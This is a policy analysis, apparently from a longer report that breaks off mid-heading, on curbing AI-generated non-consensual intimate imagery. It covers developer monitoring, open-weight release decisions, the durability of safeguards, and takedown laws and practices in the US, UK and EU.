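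For an ordinary app, only the developer has data on users' requests, so outsiders can study requests only when a service makes them public, as X did with those to Grok. AI Forensics collected 50,000 user requests and 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women.

Some developers already collect data on misuse. OpenAI says it has studied how harms appear in real use and changed its evaluations in response. Black Forest Labs looks for patterns of misuse on its hosted services and among outside developers, and may ban offenders. Neither company gives figures. Even a few would help, such as the number of refused requests for sexual images of real people and the share of users who tried again within an hour after a refusal.

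A filter that missed an image when the model made it may miss it again when searching the records, so the developer needs people to review some of the images that passed. If one edit in 10,000 is synthetic NCII, reviewers would have to look at about 30,000 random edits to be 95% sure of finding at least one. If they focus on a group of suspicious edits where the rate is one in 100, about 300 would be enough. They would still need a smaller random sample of the remaining edits, in case their method of choosing suspicious ones misses the same images as the filter.

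Such reviews intrude on users who have done nothing wrong and on the people in their photos. The developer can limit the intrusion by letting only a few trained reviewers see any material. After each review, it can record the decision and delete the picture unless it needs the picture as evidence.

Reports from victims can reveal images that the filter and the reviewers missed, but they will miss most private use. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* tells people to open the Grok chat or image they want to report. Someone whose classmate made a picture and kept it on his phone has no chat or image to open, and probably does not know the picture exists.

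Every few months, the developer can use the records to update the test by replacing some of its requests with ones modelled on those that users made, including requests that got past the filter. The rest should stay the same so that the developer can tell whether a change in the failure rate comes from the product or the test.

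## What should change in decisions to release open-weight image models

Most people who make synthetic NCII probably use a website, bot or app rather than running an image model themselves, and they have no reason to ask what is behind it. Medeiros and colleagues counted 1,049 mentions on 4chan of the sexual model that users there discussed most, and 18 on the Reddit forums, where users were mainly interested in commercial tools. Adjusted for the number of posts, the model came up about 16 times as often on 4chan.

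Publishing a model's weights can affect even people who only use ready-made apps, because the operators who supply those apps can download a capable model instead of building one. A release therefore matters mainly because of what a few operators and adapter makers can do with it for everyone else.

### From the developer to the user

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the route from a model's release to its misuse as a supply chain. A developer publishes the weights, and hosting sites distribute them. Other people download the model, alter it or train adapters for it, and upload the results, which someone else may alter again. App operators build products on the altered versions, and their customers make the images. A skilled person can skip the app and run the model at home. There are few developers and hosting sites but many users, so Kamachee and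 colleagues see developers and hosts as the critical bottlenecks.

Adapter makers matter because a general model can usually draw a body but not a particular person, and an adapter adds the likeness. Hawkins and colleagues found that at the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 altered models tagged "celebrity", at least 80% of which were LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them, an average of about 5,300 downloads per account. Half of the accounts had uploaded one model each, and one account had uploaded 975. Tips for all the models came to roughly $1,500, so money was not the main attraction for most makers.

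The researchers also hand-labelled about 2,000 person-specific models from Civitai and the general repository Hugging Face, and 96% of them imitated women. The word "celebrity" covered a wide range of people. More than 1,000 of the Civitai models had tags referring to Instagram, and one target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures don't show how much NCII anyone made. Someone who downloads a model may make thousands of pictures with it or none, and some people wanted ordinary portraits. The tag "nude" appeared on only 0.2% of the models and "sexy" on 14.5%, but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The figures also leave out adapters that people kept private or traded in closed groups.

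Adapter uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its first open-weight models. Hawkins and colleagues examined adapters for those models on Civitai and found that, by December, 44% targeted identifiable people. A new release can evidently attract adapter makers quickly, though some of the growth might have happened anyway because uploads had been rising since 2022.

### Whether nudify tools run on open-weight models

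Nobody has systematically traced nudify tools to their underlying models, as Ding and colleagues pointed out. Kamachee and colleagues include this link in their account of the supply chain but do not test it.

The best direct evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who attributed much of the material on forums to open-weight models. However, they left out 2,363 pictures in which someone had altered only part of a real photograph, because detection software often misclassifies them as unaltered. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most important product, since most nudify sites sell edits that undress a person in a real photograph.

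Timing gives some indirect support. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count by the research company Graphika of 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023, a year after the first popular open-weight image generator appeared. But the business is older than that generator. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Telegram bot that had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020, using cruder techniques.

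Operators also have a commercial reason to prefer open weights. A hosted provider can cut off a customer who sends it thousands of undressing requests, but nobody can take back a downloaded model. The Storm-2139 group sold access to hosted services, but it needed stolen credentials, and Microsoft disrupted it through the courts. Most nudify tools therefore probably run on open-weight models. A developer should record this as an assumption in its threat model, since examining a few seized servers could confirm or refute it.

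### The argument that the harm is foreseeable

Kamachee and colleagues begin with two releases from 2022. In April, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 as a hosted service. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it blocked explicit requests and suspended suspicious users. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people. In August, Stability AI published the weights of a model trained on web data containing pornography. The company added a licence and a safety filter, but users could switch the filter off. Altered versions of the model became the main tools for making synthetic NCII.

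The same pattern then appeared in video. In October 2025, the researchers identified the ten most downloaded families of open-weight video models and counted search results for each on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. Two families accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums.

The researchers divided each model family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results to see which models people used disproportionately for sexual material. A ratio above 1 means the family made up a larger share of the sexual results than of the others. The researchers singled out four families.

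| Model family | Results on Reddit | Altered models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| B | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| C | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| D | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only family A is above 1 on every measure, so the case against the other three is weaker than the paper suggests. The counts also include all sexual material, much of which may not show real people. The concentration is more convincing, and fits Cui and colleagues' finding that one family produced two thirds of the videos on a forum where people do target real individuals.

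Developers disclosed little about prevention. Of the ten, two said they had filtered sexual content out of their training data and two said they had tested for sexual output, but one in each pair said so only in an email to the researchers. Five had licences that mentioned NCII. None reported removing the capability after training, releasing the model in stages or testing how it behaved after someone altered it. The researchers read only English-language reports, and some developers may have done more than they published.

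Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" if they train a realistic video model without effective filtering, omit adequate safeguards after training and then publish the weights. They add that hosting sites make the harm worse if they don't look for models designed for NCII and remove them.

The claim that misuse is foreseeable is strong, since any developer releasing a model today can look up what happened after 2022. Foreseeability could also matter in court. An Arkansas law of April 2025 allows the state's attorney general to sue a developer whose image generator made sexual deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. In a lawsuit against Stability AI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the plaintiffs allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexual images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit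 against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). But a developer that can foresee misuse may still not know how much abuse the release will add.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who the offenders are and what resources they have.
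2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open weights add to the harm.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and found a considerable marginal risk. Skilled people had always been able to make fakes with photo editing software, but open-weight models could be tuned to a specific person, and non-experts could then use the tuned models. The researchers thought it was generally too late to stop general models from spreading, because many already ran on a phone or laptop, but they considered it feasible to remove models tailored for NCII.

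A developer in late 2026 faces a different comparison because the existing tools now include several generations of open-weight models. A new model that is no better than those adds almost nothing to what offenders can already do. The effect of a better model depends on what it does better and which offenders need that improvement.

| Improvement | Who gains most | What to compare with existing open models |
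|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Operators who give away free images, and hobbyists with ordinary computers | Cost and memory needed per image |
| More realism | Extorters and former partners, who need others to believe the picture | How often viewers take it for real |
| Better photo editing | Anyone whose target is a private person | Likeness from one ordinary photo, without an adapter |
| Video | Operators with a new product to sell, and offenders who want something more humiliating | Length, likeness and the hardware needed |

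Photo editing probably deserves the most weight. A good editing model needs no adapter and only one picture, which is all the student in the earlier example has. Data from Cui and colleagues offer some support for this. Non-celebrities made up 60% of the targets in videos, which a maker can produce from a single photo, and 53% of the targets in still images. The difference is modest, and other factors may have contributed to it.

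Cost is a bigger barrier for video than for images. Cui and colleagues report that a typical open image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a typical video model needs 24, more than many people's computers have. One developer's hosted service charged about 17 times as much for a clip as for an image. A release that made video as cheap to generate as images could add a lot of harm even if its videos looked no better. More realism would make little difference to the man who made pictures for stag parties, since everyone there knew they were fake.

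An invented example shows why site operators matter most in the calculation. Suppose ten nudify sites, each with 200,000 visitors a month, adopt a new model, and the share of visitors who make a picture and send it to someone rises from 5% to 6%. That adds 20,000 pictures a month. If 500 hobbyists also make 20 more pictures each a month, they add 10,000. Two thirds of the extra pictures then come from site visitors, who have never heard of the model.

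Developers who compare each new model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative increase in misuse. If five releases in a row each raise the share of successful visitors by a fifth, it ends up about two and a half times as high (1.2⁵ = 2.49), though each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Developers should also compare a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model from two years earlier.

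### How durable the safeguards are

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, offer a useful way to measure a safeguard. They add up the time an offender needs:

total time = t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ is the time it takes to make and check one image, and Q is the number of attempts needed to be fairly sure of success. Users of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so t₁ is zero and the developer has to make Q very large. With open weights, the developer should aim to make t₁ almost as large as the effort of training a new model.

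The operator of a nudify tool has to undo a model's safeguard only once for all the customers to benefit. If that takes a skilled person 200 hours and the resulting site has 200,000 visitors, the work amounts to 3.6 seconds per visitor. A safeguard that none of those visitors could undo alone may therefore do nothing to protect the people they target.

Output filters, which check finished images, are easy to disable in open-source settings, according to *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026). They may still prevent accidents and stop people who don't know how to change the software.

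The best-known real case of filtering training data is Stability AI's series of image models. After its August 2022 release, the company filtered adult images out of the training data for the next generation, released that November. Users complained, and Kamachee and colleagues believe the company went back to training on sexual images for the July 2023 generation. They counted the altered versions of each generation on Civitai.

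| Generation | Filter for adult images | Sexual versions | Sexual versions per other version | Other versions, by implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Little | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| November 2022 | Yes | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| July 2023 | Apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

Sexual versions of the filtered generation were about 200 times rarer than those of the first. But other versions were also about 80 times rarer, so people hardly used the filtered generation for anything. Relative to other uses, sexual use fell by 59%. The filter may have caused some of this unpopularity, since some users said they abandoned the model because it could not produce nudity. Others disliked how it handled celebrities and artists' styles.

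This filtering probably prevented little abuse at the time, because everyone could keep using the first generation. But it kept the release's marginal risk, meaning how much it added to the problem, close to zero.

Creţu and colleagues studied filters that remove images of children from training data, which child-safety organisations recommend because a model can combine two subjects it learned separately. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the filters with a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions in a very large dataset. Producing the combination with models trained on the filtered data took only a few more attempts, and further training could restore the missing subject even after perfect filtering. Filtering also had side effects, such as making playgrounds harder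 to generate. The researchers conclude that current filters give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) is more hopeful, citing research by O'Brien and colleagues, who found that filtering made models more resistant to later tampering. However, they tested language models, and the result may not carry over to image models. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough further training can always undo a filter but argue that the extra work still deters people. The disagreement is partly about which people a filter would deter. It may well deter a curious beginner with a downloaded model, but an operator with paying customers has a strong financial reason to do the work.

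**Concept removal and safety tuning.** Developers can also train a finished model further so that it no longer produces a given subject, or so that it steers away from harmful requests. *A Concept is More Than a Word* proposes representing the unwanted subject by many varied prompts instead of a single keyword. According to Kamachee and colleagues, unusual prompts or a little retraining can partly reverse most of these methods. Some newer ones last longer. One from 2025 withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, and the model could still learn from harmless ones. Nobody has shown that any of these methods would withstand a business that can spend months trying to reverse them.

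A developer can stage the release by offering the model as a hosted service first, studying how people misuse it and publishing the weights later. The order matters because a developer can't recall weights once it has published them. A hosted trial will reveal what ordinary users ask for, but less about what an operator could build, unless the developer also lets selected testers alter the model.

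Some developers may decide to keep a model hosted permanently. This lets them refuse requests, log activity and ban users, but the Grok episode shows that they won't necessarily do so. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer. A fair comparison is between the open release and the hosted service as the company would actually run it.

A licence that bans NCII won't stop an anonymous operator, and Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open weights effectively unenforceable. A licence might still help against identifiable companies, such as an app developer or a cloud provider that rents out the model.

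When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing decent sample images. Hugging Face had stricter rules that required consent, but it still hosted almost 200 of the person-specific models in the study. Civitai did better with models intended for child abuse material, which it made an effort to keep out. It blocked 400 attempts to upload them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there that were designed to imitate minors realistically.

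Deleting models after publication works less well. After Civitai banned models of real people, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite removal requests. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models on one archive had at some point been deleted from their original site but were still available. Hosting sites should therefore check models before publishing them, and a developer can ask the main sites to agree to this before releasing the weights.

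### The case for openness

Most altered versions of image models are unrelated to NCII. Hawkins and colleagues found that among the more popular versions of Stability AI's models, about 7% imitated identifiable people and 4% had names that advertised sexual content. For Black Forest Labs' models, the figures were 29% and 5%. The rest served other purposes, such as reproducing a particular drawing style.

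Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can examine a model closely and repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when a company changes or withdraws a hosted model. Yang and colleagues could separate Alibaba's model from the filters around it only because they could run the model themselves. A hospital can process images without sending them to another company. Small firms can build products without paying to train their own models, which makes it harder for a few companies to dominate. People other than the developer can also decide what a model may depict.

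That last benefit conflicts most directly with preventing NCII. Artists paint nudes, and adults may want sexual images of themselves or of people who don't exist. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that these uses require the same capabilities as NCII, or very similar ones. Laws aimed at tools face the same difficulty. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI is challenging the ban as unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is scathing about the company's owner but considers the law very badly drafted.

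Many of these benefits would remain if developers filtered sexual content out of the training data. Neither the hospital nor a firm that makes advertisements needs a model that can generate pornography. But filtering limits what artists can make, and it can make a model worse at drawing people in general. Supervised access to unreleased weights could meet some of researchers' needs, though the company would then decide who may study the model. The benefits for privacy and competition depend more on publishing the weights.

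### Whether restraint is pointless

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's caution can still help when capable models are already in circulation. They answer the opposing view, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, with an analogy to online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone determined to find them, but a study they cite concluded that removing links from search results increases legal sales by 11% to 14%. They expect obstacles to work particularly well against NCII because many offenders are teenagers with little skill.

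The analogy supports action by search engines, app stores and hosting sites better than it supports withholding a model. A teenager who can't find a nudify site may give up, but he won't notice which model the site uses. Withholding a model mainly affects the site's operator, who is not a casual user and is probably less likely to give up.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects. A large public set of training images appeared in March 2022, and researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023. Its publisher issued a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. This example supports the sceptic's point that old models remain in use, but it also shows that each careless release can cause harm for years.

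Withholding a new model that merely matches existing ones prevents almost nothing, as the sceptic says. Withholding a better model prevents the additional misuse until someone else releases an equivalent. In the example with ten nudify sites, the new model added 30,000 pictures a month. If a competitor would release an equally capable model in six months, waiting prevents 180,000 pictures, but if the competitor would release it next week, waiting prevents only about 7,000. Releasing the model with a safeguard might prevent fewer pictures each month, but it would keep the benefits of openness.

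### Questions for a release decision

A release decision should depend above all on whether an operator could make the model into a one-click nudify tool that is better or cheaper than what he can already build. A developer can estimate this by giving a few ordinary app programmers, not security specialists, the weights, a modest budget and several weeks. The programmers shouldn't build an actual nudify tool, which may be illegal even as a test. Instead, the developer can follow the example of Creţu and colleagues by removing a harmless subject from the model with the same method it used for sexual images, then asking the programmers to restore it in a simple app. A harmless subject may be easier or harder to restore than nudity, so the result is only a guide. But if the programmers succeed in a weekend, the developer should assume that an operator could restore nudity just as quickly.

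The developer should also answer these questions in writing before it publishes anything:

- Does the model improve on the best open alternatives in cost, realism, photo editing or video, and by how much over the last two years' releases combined?
- How much of each safeguard remains after someone has altered the model?
- What has a period of hosted use revealed, and did testers have a chance to alter the model during it?
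- Have the main hosting sites agreed to check adapters for real people before they publish them?
- Which of the expected benefits require public weights, and which would survive a filtered or hosted version?
- How soon is another developer likely to release something equivalent?
- What test result would make the company decide against release?

A company should write down and date its standard for releasing a model before testing begins, because a company that has already announced a launch will find it easy to decide that the results are good enough.

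## What should change in takedown systems

Once someone has made synthetic NCII, a takedown system can limit how many people see it. Existing systems suit public posts, which a victim can find and report. Many offenders instead send the images to a few people the victim knows, in conversations she can't see.

### Notice and removal

Under notice and removal, the victim finds the image and reports it to the platform. In the United States, her request must identify the image, state her good-faith belief that she did not consent to it and include her contact details, according to the National Law Review. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

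The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces companies' takedown duties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the FTC's chairman advised companies to accept requests from people without an account, give each request a tracking number and explain any refusal.

The takedown process cannot begin until the victim knows about the image. Most of the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed heard about the images from the offender, friends or relatives. A stranger emailed one of them a link to the picture. Another was at work when people began messaging her about a false account in her name.

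Many victims who know about the abuse never report it. In the ten-country survey, Umbach and colleagues found that 38.8% of victims of image-based sexual abuse had reported it to a platform or anyone else. Another 14.3% had only confided in someone, 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest did not answer. Even if platforms handled every report perfectly, they would miss about half of the victims.

Reporting can also be an ordeal. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*. The victims said that reporting forms were too narrow to describe what had happened to them, and that platforms responded inconsistently and seldom took action.

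### Hash matching

Hash matching can block an image before anyone reports it. Adults can use StopNCII, a free service run by Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline. According to the FTC, the victim selects the picture on her phone or computer, and the software turns it into a digital fingerprint, or hash. The service sends only the hash to participating platforms, which compare it with uploads and block any match. The American clearinghouse NCMEC runs a similar service for images of minors, called Take It Down.

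In one common design, the fingerprint, or hash, is a string of 256 ones and zeros that records the picture's broad pattern of light and dark. Two pictures match if 31 or fewer digits differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 digits, while a resized copy usually differs from the original in only a few. Heavier edits can defeat the comparison, so *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls hashing a partial solution.

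With synthetic images, the victim may also have no copy to fingerprint, because she never took the picture and has only heard about it. Each new picture the offender generates from the same photo has a new fingerprint, too. If he makes 20 pictures and she obtains five, platforms can block copies of those five but not of the other 15, or of any he makes later. Fingerprinting the ordinary photo he started from won't help much, since the fake usually looks too different.

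Face recognition could link all 20, but platforms would have to scan the faces of everyone who appears in an upload, and a face doesn't show whether the person consented. A narrower version could compare faces only in sexual images, and only for victims who ask for it. Sharing fingerprints is less intrusive. In its letter, the FTC suggests that platforms send StopNCII the fingerprints of adult images they have removed, so one successful report can protect a victim on other platforms even if she never had a copy of the image.

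### A 48-hour deadline and a group chat

The Australian offenders mostly used direct messages and private groups, some with up to 50 members. People passed one victim's picture between nearby phones by AirDrop, so no platform could have removed it. Only eight of the 15 victims said someone had shared an image of them, and the other seven knew of no shared image to take down.

An invented timeline shows what a deadline can achieve in a group chat. At 8 p.m. on Monday, a man posts a fake of his former partner to a group with 49 other members, who take six hours on average to open it. The share who have seen it after t hours is:

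1 − e^(−t/6)

The last column of the table shows a public web page that appears in searches for her name. Its views are spread over a much longer time, averaging 30 days (720 hours), so the 6 in the formula becomes 720.

| Time | Event | Group members who have seen it | Share of the page's eventual views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 p.m. | He posts the image | 0 of 49 | 0% |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | A friend tells her | 42 | 2% |
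| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | She reports it | 44 | 2% |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | A very fast platform removes it | 45 | 2% |
| Thursday, 10 a.m. | The 48-hour deadline passes | 49 | 8% |

Removal at the deadline prevents 92% of the page's views, but by then everyone in the group has already seen the picture. Removal within an hour prevents four people from seeing it. Removal that early may also stop people from forwarding the picture, unless they have saved it.

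Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of this abuse, has asked why the similar British deadline is 48 hours rather than 24 or 12, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. Even with a 12-hour limit, 48 of the 49 members would still have seen the picture. The case for a shorter deadline is stronger for posts that spread quickly in public, since Li, Zhang and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within 30 hours.

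It is also unclear how far the American law applies to private chats. The statutory text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, "including messages". IAPP's *Take It Down Act* concludes that messaging services are probably covered, but that nobody knows how broadly the FTC will read "service". Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that victims often cannot see private groups or disappearing messages. They may therefore be unable to identify the image they want removed.

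### Whether platforms act on reports

The best test of a platform's response predates these duties. In 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures resembled no real person. They made 50 posts on X, posting each picture from ten new accounts, and reported 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations.

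X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, taking 20 hours on average. It removed none of the others in three weeks. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright, but took no action against the other five. In an earlier trial, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another copy, even from the same account.

The result is less precise than two groups of 25 suggest, because X removed all the copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of one another, so these may not have been separate decisions. But even if each group contained only five independent decisions, a split of five removals to none would happen by chance only once in 252 times. The pictures averaged about eight views, so X might respond differently to a widely shared post. Low views can't explain the difference between the groups, because the copyright group had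 slightly fewer.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a working NCII process. A victim usually owns the copyright only in photos she took herself, which rarely helps her with a fake. X also passes a copyright complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image. Matlach and colleagues describe a proposal under consideration in Denmark to give people copyright control over their own face, voice and body, which would let victims use the established copyright process.

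Li told the University of Michigan that X responds to legal pressure rather than its own policies (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). If so, the new American legal duties should help. The only later check of platforms under the Act appears to be Indicator's. In May 2026, Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms and found some kind of form on all but Apple's App Store, though several were hard to find or required an account. It did not test whether the platforms removed anything.

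Researchers could repeat the 2024 test on several platforms with little change, though it should now include duplicate copies and images sent in messages. Platforms could also publish their own figures. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, asks them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how often they restore an image.

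### The law in December 2026

| | Removing images | Creating images | Supplying nudify tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Within 48 hours of a valid request, since 19 May 2026 | Not covered by the federal Act; an offence in some states, such as Texas | Banned in Minnesota, where xAI is challenging the law |
| United Kingdom | Within 48 hours of a report; start date unclear | An offence since 6 February 2026 | An offence under an Act passed in April 2026 |
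| European Union | No fixed deadline | Left to member states | Banned since early December 2026 |

The FTC (2026) announced in a press release that American enforcement had begun and that victims could report platforms on a new website. Platforms can be penalized $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can complain if 48 hours pass without a response. The agency does not appear to have brought a court case under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by early December. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that vague wording lets companies do the minimum, and until the FTC brings a case, nobody will know what counts as a "reasonable" effort to find copies.

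The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools because the companies seemed to have no process for victims to request removal. It added that the letters were not a formal finding. The Act fits these tools poorly, because a nudify site could add a removal form and still undress anyone whose photo a customer uploads, and the victim would seldom know which site to contact.

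British law goes further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a non-consensual intimate image, with effect from 6 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences*). The later Crime and Policing Act adds the 48-hour duty, which also requires search services to remove results and is enforced by the regulator Ofcom (Hanson). When the government announced the plan, it said companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue (JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*). The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that individuals can be criminally liable for failing to comply.

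The start date of the British removal duty is less clear. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) described it as binding the day after the Act passed. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the start date for the whole Act, but DWF's guide says only certain provisions began then.

The European dates refer to different stages. Negotiators agreed on the AI Omnibus, the package containing the ban on nudify tools, on 7 May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) still called the ban "impending" in *Targeted and Ignored*, and it took effect in early December. The separate directive on sharing NCII gives member states until 2027 to implement it. Shultz and colleagues add that none of the EU's laws sets a fixed deadline for removal.

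### Action against the person who made the image

After a platform removes a picture, the offender can make another in a minute. Suspending his account could do more to stop him, depending on what he would lose. A student or former partner who uses his main account would lose his contacts and message history, but an extorter would open a new account. Platforms already have strike systems for repeated copyright violations, and Pfefferkorn asks whether they will apply those systems to NCII.

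Records from a hosted tool can identify offenders. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn write on the technology site Techdirt that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. Images of adults have no equivalent reporting system, so the tool's operator would have to act on its own or wait for a police request.

Operators of hosted generators could limit repeat creation by keeping, for a few months, a fingerprint of each picture they generate of a person and a record of the account that requested it. If a victim or recipient later reports a fake, the operator could match it to an account and find the other pictures that account made. It could then delete any copies on its servers, send their fingerprints to StopNCII and stop the account from editing people's photos. If the account had made 20 pictures, the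 victim would not need to find them all herself or know which chat produced them.

This would not affect nudify tools or privately run models. It would also create a sensitive record of what people make. Fingerprints reveal less than stored pictures, but an operator should still restrict who can search them and require a copy of the reported image for every search.

### Recipients, warnings and schools

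The people in a group chat see the picture before the victim does, so they can report it sooner. Suppose that each of the 49 members would report it with a probability of 5% immediately after opening it, and that the platform removed it at once. The average number who would see it is:

(1 − 0.95⁴⁹) ÷ 0.05 = 18

That compares with 45 if the victim has to find out and report it herself. If only 1% of members would report it, the average is 39. Friends who encourage the offender may never report him, but members of a workplace group or a group that includes the victim's relatives are more likely to. Real platforms also take longer to act, so these numbers are the best case.

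Under the American law, only the person shown or an authorised agent can make a valid takedown request, so a platform can treat a recipient's report like any other complaint. Legislators could require quick review of recipients' reports without requiring automatic removal. Recipients won't always know whether the person shown consented, but someone who receives a nude picture of a colleague can often guess.

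Recipient reports work with end-to-end encryption, which prevents a chat company from reading messages, because the recipient's phone has already decrypted the picture and can send it to the company with the report. Requiring the company to scan every private message for matches would be much more intrusive and might lead it to weaken encryption for everyone.

A messaging app could also warn people before they send a sexual image. The app can detect nudity on the phone itself, without uploading the picture. The Australian experiment with a fake upload site suggests that some people would stop, but nobody appears to have tested this in private chats. The warning could say that sharing without consent may be a crime and that any recipient can report the sender. Adults who share their own pictures would see it too, so they should be able to dismiss it with one tap.

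Schools can reach people whom a platform can't identify. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 that students had used nudify tools on classmates, with at least 600 known victims. A head teacher may know within an hour who belongs to the group chat where the images are being shared. The school can contact families, tell pupils to stop sharing the images and keep the offender away from the person he targeted.

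A school needs a written procedure before an incident happens. It should name the staff member in charge and specify when to call the police. Staff should record who reported the image, when, and which accounts were involved, but should not copy or forward it, because a sexual image of a pupil may be illegal to possess. Pupils should be able to tell an adult other than a parent. In Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had.

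Schools and platforms can't control copies on the offender's own devices. British courts will be able to order him to delete them, and must give reasons if they decide not to, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Such an order can come only after a conviction or other court proceedings, and it can't retrieve images he has already sent.

### Search results, adverts and web services

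Search engines, app stores and advertising networks can reduce the number of people who find a tool or a public image. Shultz and colleagues tested how well search engines do this. In September 2026, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites associated with sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. They found results for 50 members, including about one in six of the women.

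Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. That is roughly 3% of the women in the Parliament. For another 22, the researchers found pages that showed the politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. A rule about removing intimate images may not cover such a page, because it contains no intimate image until a visitor makes one.

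Google's results for ten members still included a website that authorities had seized nearly four months earlier. The links no longer led to pictures, but anyone who searched for these politicians could see their names connected with the site. Victims currently have to request removal one web address at a time. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines automatically remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. This would take little effort and, if the seizure was lawful, would pose less risk to lawful speech than judging pages one at a time.

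The same researchers want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. A study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale suggests that a few companies could make a difference. They examined 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 88 sites that hosted synthetic NCII, including 38 dedicated to it, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) names Cloudflare, Google and Proton among the dominant suppliers.

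These companies differ in what they can do. Cloudflare often relays traffic for sites hosted elsewhere, so it can stop protecting and speeding up a site but can't remove the files. An email provider can close an account but can't take down the website. Operators may also find new suppliers. Cutting off service to a site dedicated to abuse harms little lawful speech. The other 50 sites also hosted other material, so their suppliers should press them to remove the abusive pages before withdrawing service.

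### False reports, lawful speech and cost

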